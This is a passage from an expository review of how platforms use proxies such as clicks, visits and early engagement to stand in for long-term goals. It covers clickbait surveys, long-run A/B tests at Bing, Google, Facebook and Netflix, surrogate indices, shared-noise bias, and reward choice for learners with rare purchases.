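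The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and probably only about 65 of these were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test. In the study's figures, users were less likely to like or repost content they disagreed with, although Stanford HAI reported that they were more likely to engage with it. A mismatch of values also doesn't prove that people got posts they didn't want, since someone who cares most about kindness may use X to follow football. Milli and colleagues avoid that problem by asking people directly.

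*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that X did not respond to a request for comment. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and added, "This is no longer true." He said X knew that angry replies led people to see more ragebait, and that the algorithm's prediction of replies had contributed most. He also said that in July X began to give that prediction 15 times the weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

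Bier's statement is better evidence for the loop than the 65 or so replies, because X could observe what its reply predictor did. The tenfold reduction is harder to assess, because he did not say how X measured ragebait. X's fix resembles Facebook's practice of giving interactions between friends more points than those between strangers. The fix still rewards replies, on the assumption that friends argue less or that their arguments are worth more.

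### People who say they avoid clickbait

Surveys about clickbait give different results from traffic records. Vijaykumar (2026), in *The clickbait paradox*, showed 203 adults mock social media posts that were either true or false and written either plainly or as clickbait. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, especially the clickbait. They also found clickbait less truthful and less credible, and the style lowered these ratings more for true posts than for false ones. The reluctance to engage with clickbait was concentrated among people with higher news literacy scores, while those with lower scores were more likely to find clickbait credible.

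*Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* (2025) analyses 25,600 tweets by news organisations and finds that those with more sensational features got more likes. This conflicts with what Vijaykumar's participants said about liking posts, but the tweets were about different stories, and a dramatic event may attract both sensational wording and likes.

Upworthy's tests avoided this problem by comparing headlines for the same story. *The Upworthy Research Archive* records 538 million random assignments of visitors to versions of a headline and picture. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) analyzed these tests and found that negative words increased clicks. According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023), Upworthy and similar publishers arrived at the style now known as clickbait through such testing. But the title of another study of Upworthy's headlines,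 *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025), indicates that withholding information doesn't always work. The tests can't show whether visitors were glad they had clicked.

People can honestly say that they avoid clickbait even when a site's logs show that it gets more clicks. Vijaykumar asked about liking, commenting and sharing, which other people can usually see, whereas a click is private. A reader might click on a story about a celebrity's divorce without wanting her friends to know.

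Click rates are also so low that "unlikely" is an accurate answer for almost any headline. Visitors ignored each of Upworthy's two fracking headlines about 99% of the time, so a survey respondent who said she was unlikely to click on either would have been right. The small difference between their click rates would still have decided the test.

Logs count clicks, while surveys count people. Suppose everyone clicks on a plain headline 1.5% of the time. Nine people in ten dislike a teaser and click on it only 0.5% of the time, but the tenth clicks on it 20% of the time. The teaser's overall click rate is

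$$0.9\times0.5\%+0.1\times20\%=2.45\%.$$

The teaser wins the A/B test easily, although 90% of readers say they prefer the plain headline and show the same preference in their behaviour. A site that could personalise its headlines would do better to show the teaser only to the people who click on it, provided the article doesn't disappoint them.

Some people click on headlines they dislike. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (2026) describes curiosity as a feeling of being deprived of information, which people try to relieve by finding the information. A headline such as "Why You've Never Heard of This Top Travel Destination" creates that feeling by using "this" instead of naming the place. A reader may find the headline irritating and still click to learn the name. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the click comes from the reader's impulsive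 self and the survey answer from the reflective self.

### Whether clicks reveal what people really want

Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say. As Milli and colleagues explain, stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and respondents may give the answers they think a researcher wants. On this view, someone who says she wants long investigations but always clicks on gossip really wants gossip, and a platform that overrides her clicks is paternalistic.

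This argument doesn't work for deceptive headlines, because people choose based on what they can see. Someone who clicks on a video mislabelled as Wimbledon highlights shows only that she wants the highlights. The argument is much stronger for gossip that is honestly labelled.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested such cases. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both. Then they gave each of 6,488 new participants one recommended article, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. Participants chose between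 the recommended article and a random one, but everyone then had to read the recommended one, which avoided the bias of comparing reactions only among people who chose to read it.

These are the results for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed, with ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
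| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay 19% more per month for recommendations based on their ideals. But they enjoyed the articles less, and it isn't obvious that feeling better off should matter more than enjoyment. Recommendations based on actual preferences did better than random ones on every measure, including how much better off people felt, so what people are inclined to read is a useful guide to what benefits them.

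On an ordinary site, only the people who choose an article read it. If the lowest rating is 1 and means no benefit, and each further point is worth the same, the actual-preference article gives an average benefit of 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 per person who sees the recommendation. The ideal-preference article gives 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16. Recommending by ideal preferences helps each reader more but reaches fewer readers, so the average benefit here is almost the same.

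Payment and future use were hypothetical in this experiment, so a sceptic could object that it only compares one set of survey answers with another. Evidence from platforms is less open to that objection. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. Returning next month reveals a preference just as clicking today does, and it is usually closer to what the platform's owner wants. If people click more on one feed but return more often to another, their behaviour contradicts the claim that clicks show what they want. However, the workshop's conclusion is only the judgement of people who work in the industry, and it doesn't include the size of the improvement.

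Less engaging feeds can be just as enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes a field test that compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and one that made toxic posts and extremely frequent posters less prominent. The test covered about 20 million posts over two months, and researchers surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform.

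Surveys are proxies too, and they have their own biases. Respondents may claim to want serious journalism to look better, and someone who has just finished an article can't know whether it will matter to her in a year. What people say they want may also be bad for others. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds that only match people's values are "a very scary and dark reality", and Milli and colleagues' re-ranked lists show how a platform might produce one. The direction of this bias seems to depend on the subject. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer.

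Survey answers are also scarce, so a platform has to predict most of them, as YouTube does. If a model predicts them mainly from clicks and viewing time, it can miss the cases where people regret what they clicked on. Surveying more people would make the predictions more precise, but the model would also need information that distinguishes a satisfied viewer from one who merely kept watching.

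## Live randomised tests: proxies compared with the goal

Surveys show what people say they want from a feed. An A/B test can measure what happens to the goal when a change to the feed raises a proxy. The main difficulty is that most A/B tests end before the goal has had time to change.

### A search engine that earned more by getting worse

A bug in a Bing experiment gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that two of the company's main measures of progress then rose, queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results.

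Kohavi and colleagues explain the rise in queries by splitting the monthly total into three parts:

$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

The design of the experiment fixes the number of users. An increase in sessions per user is good, since satisfied people come back, but an increase in queries per session often means that people are taking longer to find their answers. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. If the bug raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. But if the user also loses patience and has only 9 sessions, the total falls to 19.8. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it uses to judge experiments.

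Kohavi and colleagues don't give the length or size of the buggy test, or say whether its users came back less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, describes another test, in which Bing made its results worse on purpose. Users worked harder to complete the same task, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

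Revenue can rise without making the experience worse for users. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles on Bing that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The increase was large enough to trigger an alert for suspected bugs, but repeated tests over a long period confirmed it. The main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse, a difference from the bug that revenue alone would not have shown.

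A proxy can rise when nobody's behaviour has changed. In another Bing test, extra code ran whenever someone clicked a result, which slowed the page slightly, and recorded clicks went up. When a user leaves a page, some browsers cancel the message that reports the click, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of these messages. The delay gave more of them time to arrive.

### Ads that people learn to ignore

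Showing more ads usually raises revenue at once, but people who see many poor ads may stop looking at them. Google calls this "ads blindness" and calls the opposite, a growing willingness to click, "ads sightedness". Suppose a site shows 20% more ads and the click rate per ad immediately falls by 5% because the extra ads are weaker. Total clicks rise by 14%. If users then slowly learn to ignore ads and click on each one 15% less often, total clicks end up 3% below where they started.

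This slow change is hard to measure while the two groups are seeing different ads, since the immediate effect of the extra ads is much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated the two:

1. Before the test, both groups get the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
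2. For about three months, one group gets the new treatment, such as more ads.
3. Afterwards, both groups get the same ads again. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned during the test.

Google also tracks the learning as it happens by giving the new treatment to a second group of users, chosen anew each day from people who normally see the old version. These users see the same ads that day as the long-term group but have had almost no time to learn from them, so the difference between the two groups measures the learning so far.

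In ten such studies of ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes the changes to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to put more weight on satisfaction after the click, and later cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business. They worked on Google's search ads and were describing their own success, but a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to halve its mobile search ads without good evidence.

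The learning can take longer than three months. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of a 21-month test at Pandora, a music-streaming service, where the effects of ad load after a year could be more than double those at two months.

People may also tolerate ads better than the results from Google and Pandora suggest. Facebook kept ads out of the feeds of a random subset of users in a trial that ran from 2013 to 2025, according to its registry entry, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Researchers offered people real incentives to deactivate their accounts and found no significant difference between users with and without ads. Ads that people only tolerate would harm later revenue less than ads that lead them to ignore ads.

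### Fewer notifications and more clickbait

Facebook tested a filter that let through only the notifications it judged relevant. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but the company's analysts suspected that happier users would eventually use it more, so they kept the test running for a year. Usage slowly recovered, and by the end the people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the control group, according to the account quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Neither this account nor that of Sigerson and colleagues gives the size of the effect.

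Instagram used to choose which notifications to send with a model that predicted clicks, which favoured people who would have opened the app anyway. For example, a daily user might click on 40% of notifications but visit just as often without them, while an occasional user might click on only 8% but visit 5% more often because of them. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram began to send notifications where it predicted they would make the most difference. It then sent far fewer, and engagement did not decline.

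The test most relevant to clickbait also comes from Facebook. The company gave a random group of users a version of the feed without many of its "quality terms", the parts of the ranking formula that push down low-quality posts. Of these, the terms for clickbait and "ads farms" had the biggest impact. Sigerson and colleagues report that after one month this group was more active by most measures than users with the full formula, and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years it was less active than they were.

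This is stronger evidence than anything in Facebook's public posts about clickbait. It fits the idea that clickbait raises activity at first and drives people away later. But the test removed several quality terms at once, so clickbait may not account for the whole decline.

Results followed a similar pattern when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, a change Goodrow credited with a small gain in watch time. Sigerson and colleagues add that YouTube kept a holdout group whose feeds stayed the same. Watch time among other viewers was 0.5% lower than the holdout group's after three weeks, so a two-week test would have counted against the change, but it was higher after three months.

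### More accurate models that sold no more

At Booking.com, the proxy was the accuracy of the company's models. The company tests its models in live randomised trials, so it can compare a model's score on recorded data with its effect on the business. Bernardi and colleagues (2019) found in *150 successful machine learning models* that a better-performing model does not necessarily bring in more business. Data Science Central gives a correlation of −0.1 between improvements in the models and improvements in conversion, the share of visitors who book.

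One reason is that a model can get better at predicting clicks that don't lead to bookings. Another is that the old and new models agree about most customers, so few people see any difference. There may also be no more business to gain from a particular feature, however good its predictions become. Finally, a more accurate model may be more complex, and complex models are often slower. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%.

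Accuracy may still have value even though the correlation is near zero. Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects, and changes in conversion are small and noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But someone choosing between two decent models at Booking.com would have learned little from their accuracy scores.

### How often short and long tests disagree

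The tests above are well known partly because their results are surprising. Most experts at the workshop thought that an effect rarely changes sign between a short test and a long one, and that published accounts make such reversals look more common than they are. Work at Google by Tripuraneni and colleagues, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, found that the short-run effect usually has the same sign as the long-run effect. Kohavi and colleagues looked for Microsoft experiments in which a significant effect became a significant effect in the opposite direction as users got used to a change, and found none.

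The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. When Pinterest tested app badges, for example, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

Sigerson and colleagues list three kinds of change where reversals are more common. One is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is pricing on sites where people book ahead. The third is any change to signals of content quality or relevance, including measures against clickbait. So a site that wants to rank headlines by clicks has little reason to rely on the general rule.

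Most of the evidence for the rule also comes from tests that were too short to contradict it. Facebook's notification test took up to a year to turn positive, and its clickbait test was still positive after a month. A company that compared results at two weeks and two months would probably find no reversal in either case.

### Predicting the long-term effect from early signals

A site that can't wait for renewals can try to predict them. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, whose paper appeared in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into one forecast of the long-term outcome. In the notation of Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, the index for person $i$ is

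$$\tilde Y_i=\mathbb{E}_H[\,Y_i\mid S_i,X_i\,].$$

Here $Y_i$ is the long-term outcome, $S_i$ the early measurements, and $X_i$ what the site knew about the person beforehand. The $H$ means that the site learns the relationship from historical data, where it has already seen the long-term outcome. It then calculates the index for everyone in a new test and compares the averages of the two groups. The difference equals the long-term effect under three assumptions:

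- Assignment to the groups is random, at least among people with the same $X$.
- The change affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. This is Prentice's condition, applied to a set of proxies instead of one.
- The early measurements predict the outcome in the new test just as they did in the historical data.

Suppose readers who finish at least five articles in their first fortnight renew 60% of the time, and others 30%. A new ranking raises the share of these heavy readers from 40% to 44%. The index predicts that renewals will rise from 42% to 43.2%.

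This prediction may be much too high. Heavy readers often have more free time, which would lead them to renew regardless of what the site showed them. If free time explains half of the gap between 60% and 30%, the real gain is 0.6 points instead of 1.2. And if the ranking annoys people without affecting how many articles they finish, renewals could fall while the index rises.

Randomising the new test doesn't solve this problem, because the prediction comes from historical data in which nobody randomised how much people read. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that a media company could ever separate the effect of early activity from the habits of active people. In the Pandora test, forecasts from non-experimental data were often biased even with elaborate statistical controls, and some had the wrong sign.

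### Netflix's check on 200 tests

A biased forecast might still lead to the right decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each user's average outcome over 63 days from the same measure over the first 14 days. They then checked whether the predictions would have led to the same launch decisions as the actual 63-day outcomes, under a rule that a version launches if it shows a statistically significant gain.

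The two decisions agreed about 95% of the time. When the early index favoured a launch, the 63-day result did too in 79% of cases. The index caught 65% of the versions that had a significant gain at 63 days. For every 1,000 versions, these percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Significant gain at 63 days | No significant gain at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 62 | 17 |
| Index says don't launch | 34 | 887 |

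Netflix would have agreed with the 63-day result about 90% of the time by never launching anything, so the other two percentages are better measures of the index's usefulness than the 95%. Zhang and colleagues also found no case where following the index would have led Netflix to launch a significantly harmful version.

They argue that missing a third of the winners is acceptable. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed winners, while two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that the additional ideas would be as good as the current ones and take few resources to test.

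The study provides little evidence about clicks, because its proxy was an early measurement of the goal itself. The workshop's participants agreed that this simple kind of proxy is often hard to beat, and they distrusted elaborate indices whose movements nobody could explain. Early measurements work less well for rare events such as travel bookings, because most people have not booked anything by the end of a short test.

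Netflix's 63-day outcome also includes the 14 days used to predict it. Even if no treatment had any effect and each day's noise were independent, the 14-day and 63-day averages would correlate at $\sqrt{14/63}$, about 0.47. The real correlation from noise is probably higher, since people who watch a lot in one week tend to watch a lot in the next. A group that happened to get more of these people would score higher on both measures.

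### How shared noise fakes a correlation

The same problem arises when a company uses past experiments to choose a proxy. The obvious method is to plot each test's effect on the proxy against its effect on the goal and see whether they rise together. But each plotted effect is an estimate. Write $P$ and $G$ for the true effects on proxy and goal, and $e_P$ and $e_G$ for the errors from chance. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, then across many tests

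$$\text{Cov}(\hat P,\hat G)=\text{Cov}(P,G)+\text{Cov}(e_P,e_G).$$

The last term isn't zero, because both estimates come from the same people. If one group happens to contain more keen shoppers, it will have more clicks and purchases even if the new version has no effect.

Among the 30,000 customers of the shop with three messages, for example, the correlation between clicking and buying was about 0.26. If the shop ran hundreds of tests of changes that had no effect, the estimated effects on clicks and purchases would also have a correlation of about 0.26.

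Shared noise can even reverse the sign. Suppose the true effects on clicks and purchases have a correlation of −0.5, so that changes which raise clicks tend to lower purchases. If the noise in each estimate has four times the variance of the true effects, the shop will observe a correlation of

$$\frac{-0.5+4\times0.26}{1+4}\approx+0.11.$$

Running more tests of the same size would only make the shop more certain of this wrong answer. Having ten times as many customers in each test would reduce the noise and bring the observed correlation to about −0.28. The same noise is a problem for the check that Lee and colleagues recommend, which compares averages across arms, unless each arm has enough users.

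An easier remedy is to split the users in each test randomly into two halves and measure the effect on clicks in one half and on purchases in the other. The two errors are then independent and cancel out on average. Each half gives a noisier estimate, so in this example the correlation would be only about −0.06, but it would have the right sign. An analyst can also estimate the shared noise from individual users' data and subtract it.

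Netflix has used past tests to build a new proxy. Bibaut and colleagues developed methods for modelling how effects on different metrics relate across experiments, and combined several metrics into a weighted sum. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, then compared the new proxy with the old one by using 123 past tests to estimate how much Netflix would have gained on its long-term goal by launching whatever each proxy favoured. This estimate is more useful than the correlation between proxy and goal because it measures what the company would gain from using the proxy. But shared noise can inflate it too, since a group of users that does well by chance can both trigger a launch and appear to benefit from it.

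Netflix adopted the new metric and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time Chou and colleagues wrote. They had picked the 123 tests for their similarity to those Netflix would use the metric to evaluate in future, mostly attempts to raise engagement through changes such as better recommendations. The weights may be wrong for other kinds of change, such as a new pricing plan.

### Site visits and sales in 432 advertising tests

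Advertisers often judge a campaign by visits to their website because sales are rare. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) shows how far this misleads them, using 432 randomised tests run on Google's display network in the summer of 2015 and covering 431 advertisers. The average test lasted 20 days and included 4 million users, 70% of whom were eligible to see the ads.

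Most people eligible for an ad never see it, so comparing everyone in the two groups would add noise that hides the ad's effect. Google therefore simulated the ad auction for both groups and recorded who would have seen the ad. Johnson and colleagues could then compare only those people across the two groups.

The median increase was 17% for site visits, the proxy, across the 347 tests that recorded them, and 8% for conversions, the goal, across the 184 tests that recorded those. A conversion could be a purchase, a sign-up or a search for a nearby store. Because the two medians come from different sets of tests, Johnson and colleagues also compared visits and conversions in 69 tests that recorded both. For every 10% increase in visits, the median increase in conversions was 5% to 6%, depending on whether they counted people or events. The averages were closer to 7% once they left out extreme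 results.

People who visit a site because of an ad are less likely to buy than people who would have come anyway. Suppose an ad persuades 0.1% of viewers to visit a site where 20% of visitors normally buy. An advertiser might expect 0.02% of viewers to become new buyers, but the true figure would be nearer 0.01%.

Some of the gap may have other causes. Automated traffic can add visits but rarely purchases, and some campaigns weren't designed to produce the conversions that Google recorded. The 69 tests also had to show a fairly clear rise in visits to be included, which favours campaigns where chance exaggerated that rise.

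Visits still usually moved in the same direction as sales, which makes them a better proxy than clicks on a misleading headline. But the factor by which they overstated sales varied widely between campaigns, so the ad with the most extra visits may not bring the most extra sales, which is a risk for systems that train on visits. If the factor were constant, an advertiser could use visits to choose between ads and would go wrong only in deciding how much to spend.

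Johnson and colleagues also followed some campaigns for four weeks after they ended. Site visits kept growing relative to the control group in 58% of them but fell back in 32%, which suggests that some ads had only brought forward visits that people would have made later.

### Why most tests end before the goal moves

Tests rarely have enough users to detect an effect on the goal. In the display-advertising data, 56% of the tests that recorded visits found a significant increase, compared with 29% of those that recorded conversions. This is because, by a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires the number of people in each group to be about 16 times the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the effect. If 10% of people visit a site and an ad raises this by 17%, to 11.7%, about 5,000 people per group are enough. If 1% of people buy and the ad raises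 this by 8%, to 1.08%, each group needs almost 250,000.

For some goals, running a test longer does little to narrow the margin of error. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin for sessions per user hardly shrank over a month. New users kept joining the test, which should have narrowed it, but growing differences between light and heavy users nearly offset this. Bing therefore had to put more users into each test from the start.

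Most tests are also short. Sigerson and colleagues say they usually run for three days to three months, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. They report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a smooth curve of the kind Google found for ads, only about 15% of the final effect is visible after one week and 28% after two.

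The trend in the first few days is a poor substitute for the full result. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside a three-week test's final margin of error. The running average then drifts back towards zero, and people who want the change to succeed can easily mistake this for users growing to like it.

Companies also decide which tests to extend. Kohavi and colleagues advise against extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks, since such results usually get worse. The advice is sensible for most ideas and saves a lot of time. But Facebook's notification filter and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos both looked bad in their first weeks, and a company that always followed the advice might have dropped them. It would then have no record of short-term losses that became long-term gains, so its past tests would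 make its proxies look more reliable than they are.

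## Tests on logged data: learning when the primary reward is rare

By the rule of thumb in the last section, a site must show each of the two headlines about 450 times to tell their click rates of 10% and 5% apart, at 5% significance and 80% power. It must show each about 2,400 times to tell apart the shares of viewers who finish the article, 1% and 2%. A site that compares clicks therefore gets a result more than five times sooner, but it chooses the headline that leads fewer viewers to finish the article.

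Most large sites can manage 2,400 showings, fewer than Upworthy gave its average headline. Tests based on purchases can require far more. If one viewer in 100,000 buys after seeing one version and two in 100,000 buy after seeing the other, each version needs about 2.4 million showings. A site owner in that position will probably train on a proxy and want to know beforehand which one to trust. Logged data can help if it includes both the proxy and at least some data on the goal. Researchers can train one model on each signal, then compare how well the models do on the goal in records that neither has used.

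### Which signal finds the buyers

*Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, a 2012 working paper by Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues, studied 58 campaigns of display ads, the banners and pictures on web pages. In almost half of the campaigns, fewer than one showing in a million led to a purchase, and no campaign had a rate above one in a thousand. At one in a million, even the largest sample, of 4 million browsers, would contain only about four purchases.

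The data came from m6d, an advertising firm that normally chose who saw its ads. For the study, it also showed each campaign's ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen browsers a day, for one to five months. It recorded whether each browser's user clicked on the ad, visited certain pages of the brand's site or bought something within seven days.

For each campaign, the researchers trained three models on the same information about the browsers. One predicted clicks, one site visits and one purchases. They then ranked the browsers by each model's prediction and counted the buyers in the top 20%. The table gives the average result relative to chance, so 1 means the model did no better than picking browsers at random.

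| Information about the browser | Trained on clicks | Trained on site visits | Trained on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic statistics, such as connection speed | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| The same plus browser type and operating system | 0.80 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| The same plus visits to 100 popular sites | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.21 |

With all the information, the top fifth contained about 32% of the buyers when the model trained on site visits, 24% when it trained on purchases and 18% when it trained on clicks. A random fifth would contain 20%.

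A second measure is the probability that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. It averaged 0.49 for the models trained on clicks, which is statistically indistinguishable from random guessing, and 0.53 for those trained on purchases. In the few campaigns with well over 100 purchases, the purchase models reached about 0.6 while the click models stayed close to 0.5. In individual campaigns, about as many click models did worse than random guessing as did better, as would be expected from luck alone.

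When purchases are rare, a model can learn more about buyers from visits than from purchases. A model with only a handful of buyers to learn from will pick up coincidences, such as three of them using the same browser. Visits are common enough to avoid this. In the four campaigns with hundreds of purchases, neither signal was clearly better.

Visits are also more closely connected to buying than clicks are, because someone who buys online usually visits the brand's site but needn't have clicked on the ad. In 42 of the 58 campaigns, nobody who clicked on the ad bought anything, although Dalessandro and colleagues note that clicks and purchases were both so rare that this could be chance. They also suspect that a small group of people makes many of the clicks, that some clicks are fraudulent, and that years of rewarding clicks have produced ads that attract the wrong people. Unlike in the shop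 with three messages, clicks in these campaigns didn't show which customers were likely to buy.

Like Instagram's old notification model, a model that finds buyers may select people who would have acted anyway. Dalessandro and colleagues argue that site visits would also help to estimate how much an ad changes the chance of a purchase, because visits could predict purchases both with and without the ad. This may not work, because two good predictions can still give a bad estimate of the difference between them when that difference is small. In the display-ad tests in the last section, visits overstated the extra sales by a factor that varied between campaigns.

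A frequent signal can also help a model learn without replacing the goal. *Practical Multi-Task Learning for Rare Conversions in Ad Tech* (Dishi, Friedler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model at the advertising company Teads, where more than 30% of ad clicks may lead to a view of the advertiser's landing page and fewer than 0.1% to a purchase. The first layers of the neural network learn from both frequent and rare events. The network then splits into a branch for each, and the company uses only the rare-event branch to predict events such as purchases.

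On recorded data, giving frequent and rare events equal weight in training improved predictions of rare events by 1.17% over training on rare events alone. The gain was smaller when frequent events had 80% of the weight (0.86%) or 10% (0.55%). In a live test, the median advertiser got 2.6% more rare conversions and paid 2.0% less for each. But that test compared the new model with an older one that had a single branch for all events, so part of the gain may come from separating the two kinds. Dishi and colleagues give no margins of error.

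### A backwards reward at Thumbtack

Unlike ad targeting, which chooses people, Thumbtack's push notification system had to choose between messages. In that setting, a proxy can predict the goal well and still favour the wrong message. The system trained on a same-day signal, while the goal was a conversion within 30 days. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert. But when Lee and colleagues compared about five messages in a randomised test, the messages that did best on the signal tended to do worst on conversions, with a rank correlation of about −0.8.

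Their check needs no estimate of how much a new policy would gain:

1. Take a log in which chance decided who got which message.
2. For each message, average the proxy and the goal over everyone who got it.
3. Rank the messages by each average and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
4. Reject the proxy if the correlation is clearly negative. Otherwise, try it in a live test.

Thumbtack's rankings are confidential, but one pattern that gives −0.8 is easy to construct. Number the messages 1 to 5 by conversions, and suppose the proxy ranks them 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2. The squared differences between the ranks are 9, 9, 0, 9 and 9, which sum to 36, so the correlation is

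$$1-\frac{6\times36}{5\times(5^2-1)}=-0.8.$$

Five messages are very few for such a calculation. If the two rankings were unrelated, 8 of the 120 possible orders would still give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, a chance of about 7%. That figure also ignores the uncertainty in each average. Lee and colleagues therefore call the result directional and recommend dropping the same-day signal. The correlation turned positive when they measured the signal over a longer window, which suggests that some messages bring a quick reaction and others a slower but more valuable one.

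Synthetic data allowed a fairer test of the check because the right answer was known. Lee and colleagues compared their deliberately backwards proxy with a harmless one built the same way, except that it favoured the best message instead of the worst. Across users, both correlated about equally well with the goal (0.77 and 0.80), but across messages the correlation was −1 for the backwards proxy and +1 for the harmless one. The check's result for the backwards proxy changed little as the number of messages varied from 3 to 20.

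The results on the forest-cover data were less extreme. As the researchers put more weight on rare classes, the correlation across arms fell from 1.0 to 0.64, 0.21, −0.14 and −0.82. It turned negative while the correlation across individual cases was still slightly positive (0.05), so the check by arm detected the problem first. But the policy was already doing harm by then, so a site that relies on the check should be cautious even when the result is weakly positive.

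### Why a denser reward learns faster

In the earlier simulation with two rewards that favoured the same message, the learner improved faster with the reward it received more often. Lee and colleagues attribute this to reward density, the share of actions that give the learner a usable signal.

The researchers measure the effect on logged data by replaying a randomised log step by step. The learner picks a message for each recorded user and updates its rule only when its pick matches the logged message. With five messages, it can use only about a fifth of the log, so the results are noisy, but they show which reward leads to faster learning.

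In one replay on synthetic data from a public benchmark, random choice earned 0.641 and the best possible policy earned 0.768. After 18,000 rounds, a learner that saw its reward every time reached 0.737, about three-quarters of the way from random choice to the best policy. A learner that saw the same reward a tenth of the time reached 0.690, less than two-fifths of the way. On the forest-cover data, the learner with the dense reward was ahead at every point and ended with an accuracy of 71%, compared with 14% for random choice.

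Delayed rewards also slow learning. In another simulation, when rewards arrived a week late, the learner received none for the first week, and its whole learning curve shifted back by a week. When they arrived two weeks late, it had not settled on a policy after 60 days.

Thumbtack then ran a new live system with a reward chosen by these checks. It again used five messages and kept sending 10% of users a random one. In the random group, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom on conversions after 25 days. Adding a signal based on users' sessions roughly tripled the share of users who gave the learner any information, without changing which messages it chose. Both results matched the predictions from the earlier analysis.

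The system as a whole produced no measurable gain for the business. Lee and colleagues explain that the messages were too similar in the group of users who accounted for most conversions, so no reward could have helped there. In the one group where the messages differed, the trained policy beat random assignment by 43%. The explanation is plausible, but they label the subgroup result exploratory. They also didn't randomly assign any users to a system trained on the old reward, so the test can't show whether changing the reward helped.

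### Using clicks without rewarding them

A site with some purchases and many clicks can learn from both. HyPeR, a method by Takehi and colleagues, learns from a log in which secondary rewards, such as clicks, are always present but the target reward, such as a purchase, is often missing. It improves a policy in small steps. At each step it estimates the policy gradient, the direction of adjustment that raises the expected target reward fastest.

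Each record contributes three parts to the estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\hat q(x,a')\,g(x,a')\big]+w\,\big[\hat q(x,a,s)-\hat q(x,a)\big]\,g(x,a)+\frac{o}{p}\,w\,\big[r-\hat q(x,a,s)\big]\,g(x,a).$$

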